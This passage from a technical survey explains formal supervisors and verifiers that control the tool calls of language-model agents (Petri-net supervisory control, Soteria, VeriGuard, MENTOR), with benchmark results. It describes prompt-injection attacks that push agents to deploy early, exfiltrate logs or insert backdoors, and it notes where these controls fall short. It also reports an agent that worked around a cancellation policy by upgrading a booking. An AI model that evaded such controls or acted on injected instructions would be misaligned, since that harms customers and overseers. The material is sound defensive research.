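4. The agent books an economy seat. MENTOR now allows it to finish, which it would have refused before the booking was confirmed.

MENTOR can give its guidance as text or, if the model's next-token probabilities are accessible, by changing those probabilities directly. In the second version, it blocks tokens that can lead only to unsafe tools and raises the probability of tokens that lead to progressing tools. It still checks the finished call, because two arguments that are each acceptable may be forbidden together.

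The researchers ran each task five times and measured how often all five runs succeeded. On 51 banking tasks, text guidance raised this rate from 0% to 76% for the open model Llama 3.1, and from 82% to 90% for the stronger Qwen3.6. Changing the probabilities raised Llama's rate only to 43%. On another benchmark, Llama sometimes failed to follow the text, and changing the probabilities helped more. On retail tasks, text guidance raised the rate for the closed model Claude Haiku 4.5 only slightly, from 23% to 26%.

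Unlike Agent-C's checks, MENTOR relies on a second language model while it runs. This model turns the task description and any free-text tool results into facts that the rules can use. If it wrongly labels a trip as urgent, MENTOR may allow a business-class booking that the company forbids. Anand and colleagues also exclude tasks that require conversation with a person, so MENTOR does not currently cover the refund agent, which has to ask its customer for a code. MENTOR stops the agent from finishing while obligations remain, but only up to a set number of calls, after which the run can end with the trip unbooked.

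## A Petri-net supervisor between the model and its tools

In the booking example, Agent-C allows a booking that the agent cannot properly complete if the bank then declines the payment. A supervisor can refuse the agent's tool calls but not the bank's reply, so it can avoid this dead end only by refusing the booking until the payment has succeeded. *Supervisory control theory*, which engineers developed in the 1980s for factories and communication networks, is a method for computing such refusals in advance. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) apply it to language-model agents and prove that the result also holds for the running system under four assumptions.

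### Events that a supervisor cannot refuse

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), a survey by the theory's founders, Ramadge and Wonham, describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor can prevent *controllable* events, such as a machine starting, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as the machine breaking down. An agent's tool calls are controllable, while tool results, human decisions and incoming messages are not. The founders avoided the word "controller" because a controller usually forces a system to act, whereas a supervisor only prevents events, according to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018).

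Let L be the set of all traces the unsupervised system can produce, including unfinished ones. Let K be the acceptable traces among them, where every beginning of an acceptable trace is also acceptable, and let U be the uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

K U ∩ L ⊆ K.

In words, if a trace is acceptable so far and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the longer trace must be acceptable too. This condition defines supervisory controllability, which does not involve steerability, the subject of Apple's tests. For any non-empty K of this kind, a supervisor that permits exactly the traces in K exists if and only if K is controllable. If the condition fails, an acceptable trace can become unacceptable through an event the supervisor cannot block. If it holds, the supervisor only has to refuse each controllable event that would lead out of K.

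The rule that customers must never type a card number into the chat fails the condition. When a rule fails, one can look for a stricter rule that is controllable. A union of controllable sets is controllable, because each trace in the union belongs to a set that also contains its uncontrollable continuations. K therefore always has a single largest controllable subset, although it may be empty. If the supervisor can refuse to open the chat, the largest controllable subset for the card rule contains the runs in which the chat stays closed.

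Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the computation with a cat and a mouse in a maze of one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door but one. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. In the least restrictive solution, when either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in its own.

### Places, marks and the release agent

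Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a human for approval and then deploys the patch. Somebody could hide an instruction in the bug description that tells the agent to deploy immediately.

Gu and Zhu represent the state of this process with a *Petri net*. A Petri net has *places*, which hold *marks*, and *transitions*, which take marks from some places and add marks to others when they *fire*. A transition can fire only if it is *enabled*, meaning that each place it takes from holds enough marks. The net's *marking* is the number of marks in each place at a given moment. (Most of the literature calls marks "tokens", but Gu and Zhu avoid that word because language models also process tokens.) Here a transition is a tool call or an external event, and a mark is a fact about the process, such as an unused approval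 or one unit of a budget.

The software that holds the net, which they call the *execution harness*, runs a proposed tool call only if it passes four checks.

1. The call corresponds to a transition that belongs to this agent.
2. A separate *validator* accepts its arguments, for example because they are on a list of permitted values.
3. The transition is enabled at the current marking.
4. The supervisor permits it.

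If any check fails, the model gets an error and may propose something else. If the model follows the hidden instruction to deploy immediately, its call fails the third check because the place for approvals is empty, however the instruction is worded. The fourth check is for calls that are possible now but could lead to trouble later.

### An approval that pays for one deployment

When the human approves a release, the net adds a mark to the approval place. A deployment takes that mark away. Let A be the number of approvals so far and D the number of deployments. If the place was empty at the start, it now holds A − D marks. A place can never hold fewer than zero marks, so

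D ≤ A

at every moment of every run. This proof does not require a search through the possible states, because it follows from the arrows into and out of a single place.

Many other limits on counts work the same way. For a budget of five paid searches, the place starts with five marks and each search removes one. If each approval covers two refunds, it adds two marks. Such a *monitor place* enforces its limit exactly, but it doesn't ensure that the agent can finish, since the budget may run out first.

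A transition can also *test* for a mark and put it back. The refund automaton from the beginning effectively does this, since one successful authentication leaves it in CLEARED for any number of refunds. That may be right for an identity check, but it would be dangerous for an approval, because an attacker could reuse it.

No finite automaton can enforce D ≤ A exactly for an unlimited number of approvals. Suppose an automaton has 100 states, and consider its state after each number of approvals from 0 to 100, with no deployments yet. There are 101 such numbers, so at least two must lead to the same state. If 30 and 70 approvals do, the automaton must allow the same deployments after either. But 70 deployments are acceptable after 70 approvals and not after 30, so it will either block something permitted or allow something forbidden. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

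The difference matters less for the release agent. Its net contains one reviewer, who can approve once, so a small automaton could track the approvals. Gu and Zhu also assume a finite number of markings when they compute the supervisor. A monitor place has the advantage that its own guarantee needs no limit fixed in advance.

A mark can also carry data. If each approval mark carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved patch, and deployment requires a matching fingerprint, the agent can't use the approval of one patch to deploy another.

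### When the confirmation gets lost

Marking an approval as used is less simple when nobody knows whether the action happened. As with the refunds earlier, an agent that retries after a lost confirmation may pay twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-use codes alone don't prevent this, because the system can issue a new code for the same authorisation. In 10,152 runs across three model families, uncertain outcomes often led agents to repeat an equivalent call.

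The remedy is to keep a permanent record of each authorisation and how much of it remains, regardless of which codes the system has issued. A retry uses the same identifying key as the original attempt, so the bank can recognise the retry and return the earlier result. If the bank doesn't honour the key, the record still limits how many attempts the system admits, but it can't ensure that each attempt has only one effect.

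*Agenra* (2026), an authorisation monitor whose core has machine-checked proofs, takes a blunter approach in which an admitted attempt uses up its quota even if the outcome is unknown. This prevents a duplicate payment, but if the first attempt failed, the customer can't be paid without a new approval.

### Computing the most permissive safe supervisor

To compute the supervisor, the designer labels some markings *forbidden* and others *terminal*, meaning that the run is finished. A run may finish because the agent has completed the task, given up or handed over to a human. The computation then has two steps.

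The first step ensures safety. It starts with all reachable markings that are not forbidden and removes each one from which an uncontrollable event can lead outside the set. Because each removal shrinks the set, uncontrollable events from other markings can now lead outside it, so the step repeats until nothing changes.

**Step 2 (ability to finish)** removes each marking from which no sequence of events reaches a terminal marking without leaving the set. Removing these may again leave a marking from which an uncontrollable event leads outside the set, so the two steps alternate until neither removes anything.

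The supervisor permits an enabled tool call only if the resulting marking is still in the set. If the starting marking is in the set, this supervisor is safe, a run under it can always be finished, and it is the most permissive supervisor with both properties. If it isn't, no supervisor has both properties. Any supervisor that does have both keeps the run among markings that no uncontrollable transition leads out of and from which an end can always be reached, so neither step would have removed those markings.

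Without step 2, a supervisor that refused everything would count as a success. Step 2 guarantees that some way to finish remains open, but it can't make the agent take it.

The computation happens before the agent runs, and each later decision only requires looking up the current marking in a table. The difficulty is the number of markings. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, ten machines with five states each have about ten million states together. The release agent has at most 32 markings, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with a large company's tools.

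### Why the rollout needs a second step

The release agent may not publish anything while an incident has frozen releases. When the agent deploys a release, it starts a *rollout*, which the company's infrastructure then completes. Gu and Zhu applied the two steps to several versions of the process, three of which are especially informative.

| Rollout | Uncontrollable events | Reachable markings | Left after step 1 | Left at the end | Can the agent deploy? |
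|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | start and end of a freeze | 30 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| One phase | the same, plus completion of the rollout | 30 | 26 | 24 | no |
| Two phases | the same, plus completion of the rollout | 32 | 30 | 30 | yes |

The process model in the first row wrongly lets the supervisor stop a rollout from completing, when the infrastructure completes it without input from the agent. With this corrected in the second row, an incident can freeze releases just after a rollout starts, and the release still goes live. Step 1 removes the markings in which a rollout is under way, so the supervisor must never let one start. Step 2 then removes the markings in which the agent holds an approval, because the agent could never use that approval.

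The resulting supervisor can avoid those markings only by preventing the human from approving anything. If the human's decision and the test verdict are uncontrollable too, as they would be in practice, only the six terminal markings remain, so no supervisor can both be safe and ensure that a run can finish.

The solution is to divide the rollout into two phases. The infrastructure prepares the new version, and the agent then makes a separate call to publish it. If a freeze begins in between, the supervisor refuses the publishing call until the freeze ends. This still works when the human's decision and the test verdict are also uncontrollable. Safe deployment therefore requires a step that the supervisor can refuse after the rollout has started, and no improvement to the language model or the supervisor could have made up for the lack of one.

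### From the net to the running system

Gu and Zhu's Theorem 1 extends the safety result from the net to the running system. It states that if the supervisor is safe on the net and four assumptions hold, the system never reaches a state in which an unauthorised action has been executed. The proof considers each step of the run, which can be an admitted tool call, an external event that the harness has recorded, or an internal step such as the model's reasoning. In each case, the assumptions ensure that the net still matches the real system, and the supervisor keeps the net out of the forbidden markings.

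Their examples show that the theorem needs every one of these assumptions. The fourth has two parts.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, initial match | The starting marks describe the real situation. | The net starts with an approval that no human gave. |
| A2, matching steps | Each call or event changes the real system in the way the net represents. | The harness mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the test copy. |
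| A3, complete list of dangers | If a marking is not forbidden, the real situation it describes is safe. | The designer did not include credential leaks among the forbidden markings. |
| A4(a), mediation of actions | Every consequential action passes the four checks. | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line. |
| A4(b), mediation of events | The harness authenticates and records every external event. | An incident freezes releases, but nobody informs the harness. |

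None of these four assumptions concerns how the model chooses its proposals, so the theorem still holds if the model is changed, but adding a tool requires rechecking all four. The guarantee covers the actions the supervisor allows and, by extension, a limited part of the world.

A2 is demanding because it requires the harness to process calls and events one at a time, with nothing relevant happening between the admission of a call and its effect. If a freeze begins between the two, the net is out of date. Gu and Zhu consider translating tool calls into transitions the most error-prone part in practice.

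A4 is complete mediation, which no supervisor can establish through its own rules. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which defines when a system may release a high-risk action, likewise treats complete mediation and the exclusion of other routes as assumptions about how a company installs the system. It also explains that a check at the start of a run isn't enough, because the facts behind a decision can change and the system must therefore decide again at every access.

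A company can come close to complete mediation of actions by controlling credentials. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for cloud infrastructure, only a trusted broker has credentials that the services accept for making changes. An agent that reaches the deployment service from a command line can't make changes unless it finds or steals a valid credential. This doesn't work for events, because controlling credentials does not make an incident system report a freeze. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness check that system for freezes before admitting a release.

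### The price of a refusal

In classical supervisory control, a disabled event doesn't occur, but a language model may propose a refused action again, and each proposal takes time and money. The most permissive supervisor refuses as few actions as possible at each marking, but it can cause far more refusals over a whole run than a stricter one.

In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent can finish its task directly or enter a room first. In the room it can leave, which also finishes the task, or cause a fault, which is forbidden. Entering is safe, so the most permissive supervisor allows it and blocks only the fault. Suppose the agent proposes to enter half of the time, and once inside proposes the fault 99% of the time, perhaps because of an injected instruction. It then needs an average of 100 proposals to leave the room, so a run takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 calls to the model. With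 a stricter supervisor that blocks entry, the average is two calls. As the chance of proposing the fault approaches 100%, the ratio of the first average to the second grows without limit.

The two supervisors are equally safe, but with a limit of 20 calls, about 41% of runs under the permissive one would end unfinished, compared with about one in a million under the stricter one.

The best choice therefore depends on how likely the agent is to propose each action, and Gu and Zhu show how to compute it from estimates of those probabilities. To minimise model calls, the supervisor should refuse an otherwise safe action when the expected number of remaining calls is higher after the action than before it. This refinement only removes permissions from the safe supervisor, so a bad estimate can waste many calls but can't make the system unsafe. For example, if the agent actually proposes entry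 99% of the time and the fault only 1% of the time, refusing entry raises the average from 2 calls to 100.

The release agent is a less artificial example, since the tests and the security scan can run in either order. Gu and Zhu suppose that the model makes a useless proposal 15% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the enabled calls. But once the tests have run and the scan has not, the model proposes a premature deployment with probability *h* and the scan with probability 1 − *h*. Should the supervisor require the scan to run before the tests?

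- If either check may go first, the model proposes one of them after 1/0.85 = 20/17 attempts on average. If only the scan may, this takes 1/0.425 = 40/17 attempts. Insisting on the scan therefore costs 20/17, or about 1.2, extra refusals.
- Without that rule, the tests go first in half of the runs, and the scan then takes 1/(1 − *h*) attempts. With the rule, the second check is always the tests, which take 20/17. The rule therefore saves an average of ½ × (1/(1 − *h*) − 20/17) refusals.

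The rule avoids more refusals than it adds if 1/(1 − *h*) is greater than 60/17, which means *h* is greater than 43/60, or about 72%. At *h* = 90%, it avoids a net 3.2 refusals per run, and at 98% it avoids 23. If premature requests are equally likely after either check, neither order is better. One extra monitor place is enough to put the scan first.

The figure of 43/60 depends on the probabilities that Gu and Zhu chose for the example, so it isn't a recommendation for real release agents. The calculation also assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the model's next proposal. A real model may respond to the error by changing its plan, repeating itself or giving up, as the τ-bench study in a later section measured. For the calculation to hold, the harness must also not show the model which calls it would permit, because that information would change the model's proposals. MENTOR tells the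 model which calls would help, so the calculation doesn't apply to it.

Gu and Zhu tested the harness against prompt injection with a script in place of a language model. The script normally proposed the correct next step, but it sometimes proposed a step too early, and in up to half of its proposals it followed an injected instruction to deploy. With a filter that detected 90% of injections, about 15% of runs still had an unauthorised deployment even when there were no injections, because the filter was not designed to block premature deployments that no injection had prompted. With the harness, there were no unauthorised deployments and every task was completed, though the harness refused about 1.5 proposals per run that were not prompted by an injection. The absence of unauthorised deployments follows from how the net is constructed. The perfect completion rate is due in large part to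 the script, which always keeps trying after a refusal.

### Malicious content in permitted calls

The harness controls which actions happen, in what order and how often, but it does not establish that their content is harmless. If an attacker gets the model to put a backdoor into the patch, and the patch passes the tests, the scan and the human review, the harness will deploy it. The fingerprint on the approval proves only that the human approved this particular patch. An attacker can likewise get the agent to send stolen data to a recipient of the attacker's choice through an email tool it is allowed to use. The harness relies on the validator to judge the tool-call arguments, and Gu and Zhu do not analyse the validator.

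Refusals can reveal information. An injected instruction can make the agent try a protected action and then send out what the refusal revealed in a later, permitted call.

Some rules about content are easy to check, such as a limit on the amount of a payment. Others depend on a judgement that may be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of run-time checks for agents, gives the example of whether a message contains personal data. The paper uses "certified" only for enforcement relative to fixed yes-or-no tests, or for a limit on risk under stated statistical assumptions. Gu and Zhu's theorem is of the first kind and takes the tests as given. The second kind becomes useful when the results of permitted actions are uncertain.

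### A bound on risk learned from logs

A Petri net of this kind represents only whether an uncontrollable event is possible, not how likely it is. If every database write had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a record, and the designer had forbidden corruption, the supervisor would have to block every write.

Baheri and Wei, whose limit on risk holds whatever the model requests, accept a small risk instead and calculate it from logs of past runs (also in October 2026). An engineer chooses the yes-or-no facts that make up the state and lists the possible results of each call in each state. The method estimates how often each result occurs and puts a margin around the estimates. For *k* possible results, *n* observations and *R* combinations of state and call, the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities is at most

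β = √( (2/*n*) · ln( (2^*k* − 2) *R* / δ ) )

for all combinations at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a call has two possible results, there are 20 combinations, and δ is 0.05. If the call misfired in 12% of 4,000 observations, β is about 0.058. The true misfire rate could exceed the observed rate by half of β, so the method allows for a rate of up to 14.9%. With the same observed rate but only 100 observations, it would allow for about 30%.

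The method then works backwards from the end of the task. At each step it assumes that the model picks the most dangerous permitted call and that the probabilities are the worst within the margin. If the resulting risk exceeds the chosen budget, the method forbids calls one at a time, starting with those whose removal reduces risk most for the least loss to the task. Handing control to a human is always permitted, so some filter always meets the budget, though it may stop every run immediately.

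The margins make the bound cautious. On a small grid where the true probabilities were known, the filter's certified risk was 7.2%, while the worst possible model would have caused harm in 0.9% of runs. Baheri and Wei generated 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the bound held for all of them.

If the logs contain too few observations of a combination, the method allows for the possibility that the call always leads to the worst result on the list. In a simulated file system, the logs came from a scripted agent that had never taken a dangerous route. A filter based on the observed frequencies certified a risk of zero, and an adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2% of the combinations, and the adversary never succeeded.

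They put the same filter in front of the scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen2.5 models. None caused harm in 1,050 runs in total, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% with 95% confidence. In some runs, a file contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the largest model carried out this attack in 31 of 39 cases. With the filter, the attack always failed, and the model completed as many tasks as it did without it. The smallest model, at its most predictable setting, completed no tasks with or without the filter. The sandbox had only five tools besides the handover to a human, so these results are evidence that the method works, but little evidence that it will scale to a real company's systems.

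The bound uses data in place of Gu and Zhu's hand-written account of what can follow each action, but it still depends on people listing every possible result and choosing facts that capture everything about the past that affects what happens next. The logs can show that the chosen facts leave something out, but they cannot prove that the facts are sufficient. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact recording whether the user had confirmed the change, a statistical test raised an alarm for four of the seven combinations it could examine. It could not have raised one for a combination that the agent had never tried. A company also has to repeat the calculation if it changes the tools, their permissions or its definition of harm.

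## Proving a plan before it runs: Soteria

A supervisor has to be ready for anything the agent might propose. If the agent first writes a plan for its task, a program can check that plan before the agent calls any tools. Soteria, which researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake published in November 2026, works this way. The language model can still depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks every call during the run.

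### Tool contracts and conformance

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a *contract*. The *precondition* is what must be true of the tool's inputs, and the *postcondition* is what will then be true of its output. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number.

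A contract covers one call at a time, while *policy specifications* cover the order of calls and the data that passes between them. Like Agent-C, they use first-order logic over the trace. One requires that, before any cancellation, a check on the same reservation has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any of the reservation's flights. Another requires a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup, so the model can't make one up.

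An execution is *conformant* if its trace satisfies every policy specification and every call meets its tool's precondition. The definition leaves out postconditions, which makes sense because the agent isn't responsible for a faulty tool. A task counts as a success only if the run is conformant and leaves the right final state, so the success rate here is the same measure as the safe success rate.

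### One cancellation from request to execution

Suppose a customer writes "Cancel reservation RES123". In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent may cancel only if no flight has been flown and the customer booked within the last 24 hours.

The language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph in which each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions called *guards* determine which step comes next. The model's first attempt does not account for flights that have already been flown.

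```
First plan
  look up reservation -> compute hours since booking
     24 or less   -> cancel
     more than 24 -> refuse

Repaired plan
  look up reservation -> check for flown flights
     some flown -> refuse
     none flown -> compute hours since booking
                     24 or less   -> cancel
                     more than 24 -> refuse
```

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. The verifier must prove three things for every result that the tools' postconditions allow.

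- Every call meets its tool's precondition.
- The plan can't get stuck. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover all cases. With "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have nowhere to go.
- Every path through the plan satisfies the policy specifications. For this, the translation keeps a log of the calls on each path. At the end of the path, each cancellation in the log must have an earlier flown-flights check with the same reservation number and the right result. The first plan has a path with a cancellation and no such check, so the proof fails.

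Soteria sends the model the rule that failed, and the model writes the second plan, which passes. The model gets up to eight retries. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the one for which it could prove the most and warns the model about the unproved rules.

**Execution.** The model now calls the tools, with the remaining steps of the plan in its prompt. If it tries to cancel before checking whether any flights have been flown, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The model then runs the check, which shows that no flight has been flown, and retries the cancellation.

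The monitor repeats the checks at run time because the proof may be incomplete and the model may depart from the plan. Before each call, it tests the precondition and any rule that could forbid the call. Afterwards it tests the postcondition, and at the end of the task it checks for obligations the agent has not met. The actual values are known at run time, so the monitor can compare them without a solver.

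Complicated requests need long plans, which are harder to get right. Soteria therefore keeps a library of *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each has its own contract and proof, and a larger plan can use it like a tool. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### A dead end found before the booking

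In the earlier booking example, Agent-C detects the dead end only when the bank declines the payment, after the booking has been made. Soteria's proof can find it before the plan runs. Suppose the payment tool's contract allows two results, "approved" and "declined". A plan that books first has a path on which the bank declines. At the end of that path, the rules require a confirmation for the booking but forbid one without an approved payment, so the proof fails. Ending the plan as unsuccessful doesn't avoid the problem, because Soteria checks the rules at those endings too. A plan that takes the payment first passes, because if the bank declines, there is no booking to confirm.

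Gu and Zhu's supervisor could also avoid this dead end, but it would need a model of the whole process, while Soteria needs to examine only the paths in one plan.

Proving the plan in advance does not protect against dead ends if the model then departs from it. In the mode He and colleagues used in their experiments, the plan is only guidance, and the monitor blocks a call only if it breaks a rule at that moment. Booking first breaks no rule yet, so an agent that ignores its plan can still reach the same dead end.

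Soteria also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls that the plan permits next. This means it also blocks harmless calls that aren't in the plan. For example, if the customer asks about reservation RES456 as well, strict mode refuses the lookup because the cancellation plan doesn't contain it.

### Results on 207 tasks

The tests included 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark used for Agent-C. Another 43 came from Toolathlon, a collection of long jobs involving files, documents and other software. He and colleagues compared Soteria with four alternatives:

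- no guard at all
- NeMo Guardrails, configured so that a language model judges each call
- AgentSpec
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks contracts only at run time

Soteria reached 100% conformance with all four models on all three sets of tasks. The best result for any alternative was 93%. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed without a violation, with the best alternative's share in brackets.

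| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

Part of the gain has little to do with safety. On retail tasks without a guard, Opus often looked everything up but then didn't act. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and handed 23 tasks to a human. When it had a plan that named the change and its arguments, it always made the change.

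The Toolathlon results don't support the researchers' conclusion that safety and usefulness need not be traded off. If violations are ignored, Opus completed 30.2% of those tasks without a guard and 18.6% with Soteria. Some rules for these tasks are more like good habits, such as reading every file back after writing it, so an agent that writes the correct file but doesn't reread it counts as a failure.

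Most of the results come from a single run per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Average success was 50.8% for Soteria and 48.0% for AgentSpec, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's conformance was still clearly higher, at 100% compared with 91.2% for AgentSpec.

With plans, proofs and sub-plans but no monitor, conformance was 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini. Adding the monitor raised both to 100% and increased Gemini's success rate from 38% to 62%. Nearly all the plans passed verification, so most of the violations probably happened because the models didn't follow them. The same monitor was not tested without a plan, so it is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed.

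Like Agent-C's, the monitor's guarantee holds for any model, but the monitor can't make the model carry out an action that a rule requires later. So, at least in the mode tested, the perfect score on the read-back rule is an observed result rather than a guaranteed one.

Conformance is also checked against the formulas, which He and colleagues corrected and extended while auditing their results. In one airline run without a guard, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their monitor would have stopped the cancellation because the agent hadn't checked whether any of the flights had been flown. But the same workaround would satisfy both of their cancellation rules if the agent made that check and looked up the upgraded reservation.

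Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan after each customer message. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guard. With Gemini, the cost rose from $0.02 to $0.13. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, which can save the agent from wasted steps, and the cost with Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### When the run doesn't go as planned

The plan already includes branches for many surprises. If the agent finds that the customer booked 26 hours ago, it skips the cancellation branch and follows the refusal branch. A new request from the customer leads to a new plan, so in a conversation the proof covers only the steps up to the customer's next message.

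A broken contract is more serious. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that isn't cancelled, Soteria stops the run, because a proof based on a false contract no longer guarantees anything. Stopping doesn't undo the steps already taken. If the contract in the booking example had listed "approved" as the only possible result, the plan that books first would have passed, and the bank's refusal would have ended the run with the booking already made.

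*ToolGate* (2026), which checks contracts call by call, instead discards the bad result, sets the tool aside and tries another suitable one. This keeps the task going and works well for a search, but it could be dangerous for a payment, because the first tool may have moved the money before it returned the bad result.

If a call fails with an error such as a network timeout, Soteria reports the error and lets the model try again. The retry could repeat an action that already went through, such as a refund whose confirmation was lost.

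Like Agent-C, Soteria can miss a change in the world. The cancellation rule does not limit how old the check for flown flights can be, so the trace still satisfies the rule even if the plane has departed since the check.

### VeriGuard: a proof about the filter

A proof about a plan is useful for one request. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, instead prove properties of a filter that an agent can use for many tasks. A user states a rule in words, for example that the agent must not send emails outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, together with conditions that the function must satisfy. After a step to resolve ambiguities and a round of automatic tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

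{P} policy {Q},

known as a *Hoare triple*. It means that if P is true when the function starts, Q is true when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model gets the verifier's error and revises the code. The finished function then checks each action before the agent carries it out.

The proof doesn't cover the function's inputs. At run time, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the arguments, such as the list of recipients, and it could get them wrong. In an example from one of VeriGuard's prompts, the text is a request to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", but the extracted list contains "dona@example.com", which appears nowhere in the text. Even a verified function would then approve or reject the wrong address. Soteria's monitor avoids this by reading the arguments directly from the tool call.

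On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks such as instructions hidden in tool results, VeriGuard cut the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. A simpler guard, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. Miculicich and colleagues report that VeriGuard's attack success rate had already reached zero before they added the proof step, so this benchmark provides little evidence that the proof helps. In a test of user permissions on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o failed to block 1% of the forbidden actions, and about 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted.

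The better task completion came largely from how VeriGuard responded to violations. When it blocked the whole action, the agent completed 38.1% of tasks. When it explained the violation and asked for a new plan, completion rose to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could still proceed. Combining the explanation with a block on the offending tool call raised completion to the 63.3% reported above and stopped every attack. Soteria also combines a block with guidance, but its guidance comes from a plan it has usually verified.

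### Lean4Agent: consistent instructions and failed steps

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows, in which a designer fixes the steps beforehand and a language model carries them out. It models each workflow in Lean, a language mathematicians use to write machine-checked proofs. The check has three layers.

1. The structure must be sound, so that no step reads a variable that no earlier step has written.
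2. Each step has preconditions and postconditions, which a language model derives from the step's instructions. Lean checks that the earlier steps establish everything a later step needs.
3. After a run, the system compares the trace with the postconditions to find the step that failed. Code checks most conditions, and a language model judges the rest.

In one faulty workflow, a step collected evidence in a field called "snippets", while the step that wrote the answer expected fields called "passages" and "summary". The second layer rejected the workflow before anyone ran it.

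This layer assumes that a step *can* achieve its postconditions if its preconditions hold. It proves that the instructions fit together, not that the model will follow them. It also does not block any action, so it gives none of the three kinds of guarantee distinguished at the beginning.

The published assumption is also too broad. It applies to every step definable in the library, including one with an impossible postcondition, from which Lean could derive a contradiction and then prove anything. The automatic check evidently doesn't do this, since it rejected 21 of 40 workflows for one benchmark, but the assumption should be limited to steps whose postconditions are achievable.

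On each of two benchmarks, the researchers compared three workflows that passed with three that failed, using five models. On 50 hard software-engineering problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. With only three workflows in each group, the passing ones may have been better for reasons unrelated to why they passed.

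A repair experiment is more convincing. One software workflow that failed the check ran each step without the conversation history, although later steps depended on earlier findings. Giving the steps access to the history made the workflow pass and raised GPT-5.2's score from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

The third layer can guide repairs after a failure. On one problem from the Django web framework, GPT-5.2 fixed a symptom but missed its cause. The system traced the failure to the verification step, which had accepted the fix while tests were still failing. A revised instruction told the model to follow the whole chain of errors, and the next attempt succeeded. Repairs of this kind, together with freer rewrites by a language model, solved a further 7.5% of the software problems on average. These were second attempts at the same problems, with feedback from the tests, so they don't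 show that the revised workflows would do better on new problems.

### What must be known before the first call

Dantas and colleagues note that most methods for checking a plan before execution require a finite workflow specified in advance. Soteria relaxes this requirement by having the model write a new plan for each request, but the plan may not contain loops and must have a branch for every result that matters. This suits a cancellation, where the policy lists the cases, much better than debugging, where the next step depends on what the agent finds in the code. A plan can leave such a decision to a language model and state a condition that the answer must meet, such as enough seats on the chosen flight, but the proof then covers only that condition.

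The tools' effects have to be known too, and documentation is an unreliable guide. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The paper's checker, which relies on a language model, found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. Some tools lacked an advertised function. Others had effects that the description left out, like the paper's example of a weather tool that also saves the user's query and sends it to an analytics service.

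Soteria's run-time check would not catch the weather tool, because a postcondition covers only a tool's inputs and outputs. The tool returns a correct forecast, so it satisfies its contract even though it also sends data elsewhere. Soteria still guarantees that no *call* breaks the rules, but that guarantee doesn't cover everything a tool does once called.

He and colleagues used a language model to draft the contracts and rules, then checked them by hand. For each of the three sets of tasks, this took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 rules. A company can keep the contracts and rules when it changes the language model, and full conformance carried over to all four models tested. When a tool changes, someone has to review its contract, and any sub-plan that relies on the old contract needs a new proof.

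*Contract2Tool* (2026) automates more of this work by generating preconditions and effects from evidence about each tool. It still needs a fixed vocabulary of facts that contracts can include, such as "event identifier" or "document text". A generated contract can include "data sent to a third party" only if someone has added that fact to the vocabulary.

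## Turning written instructions into formal rules

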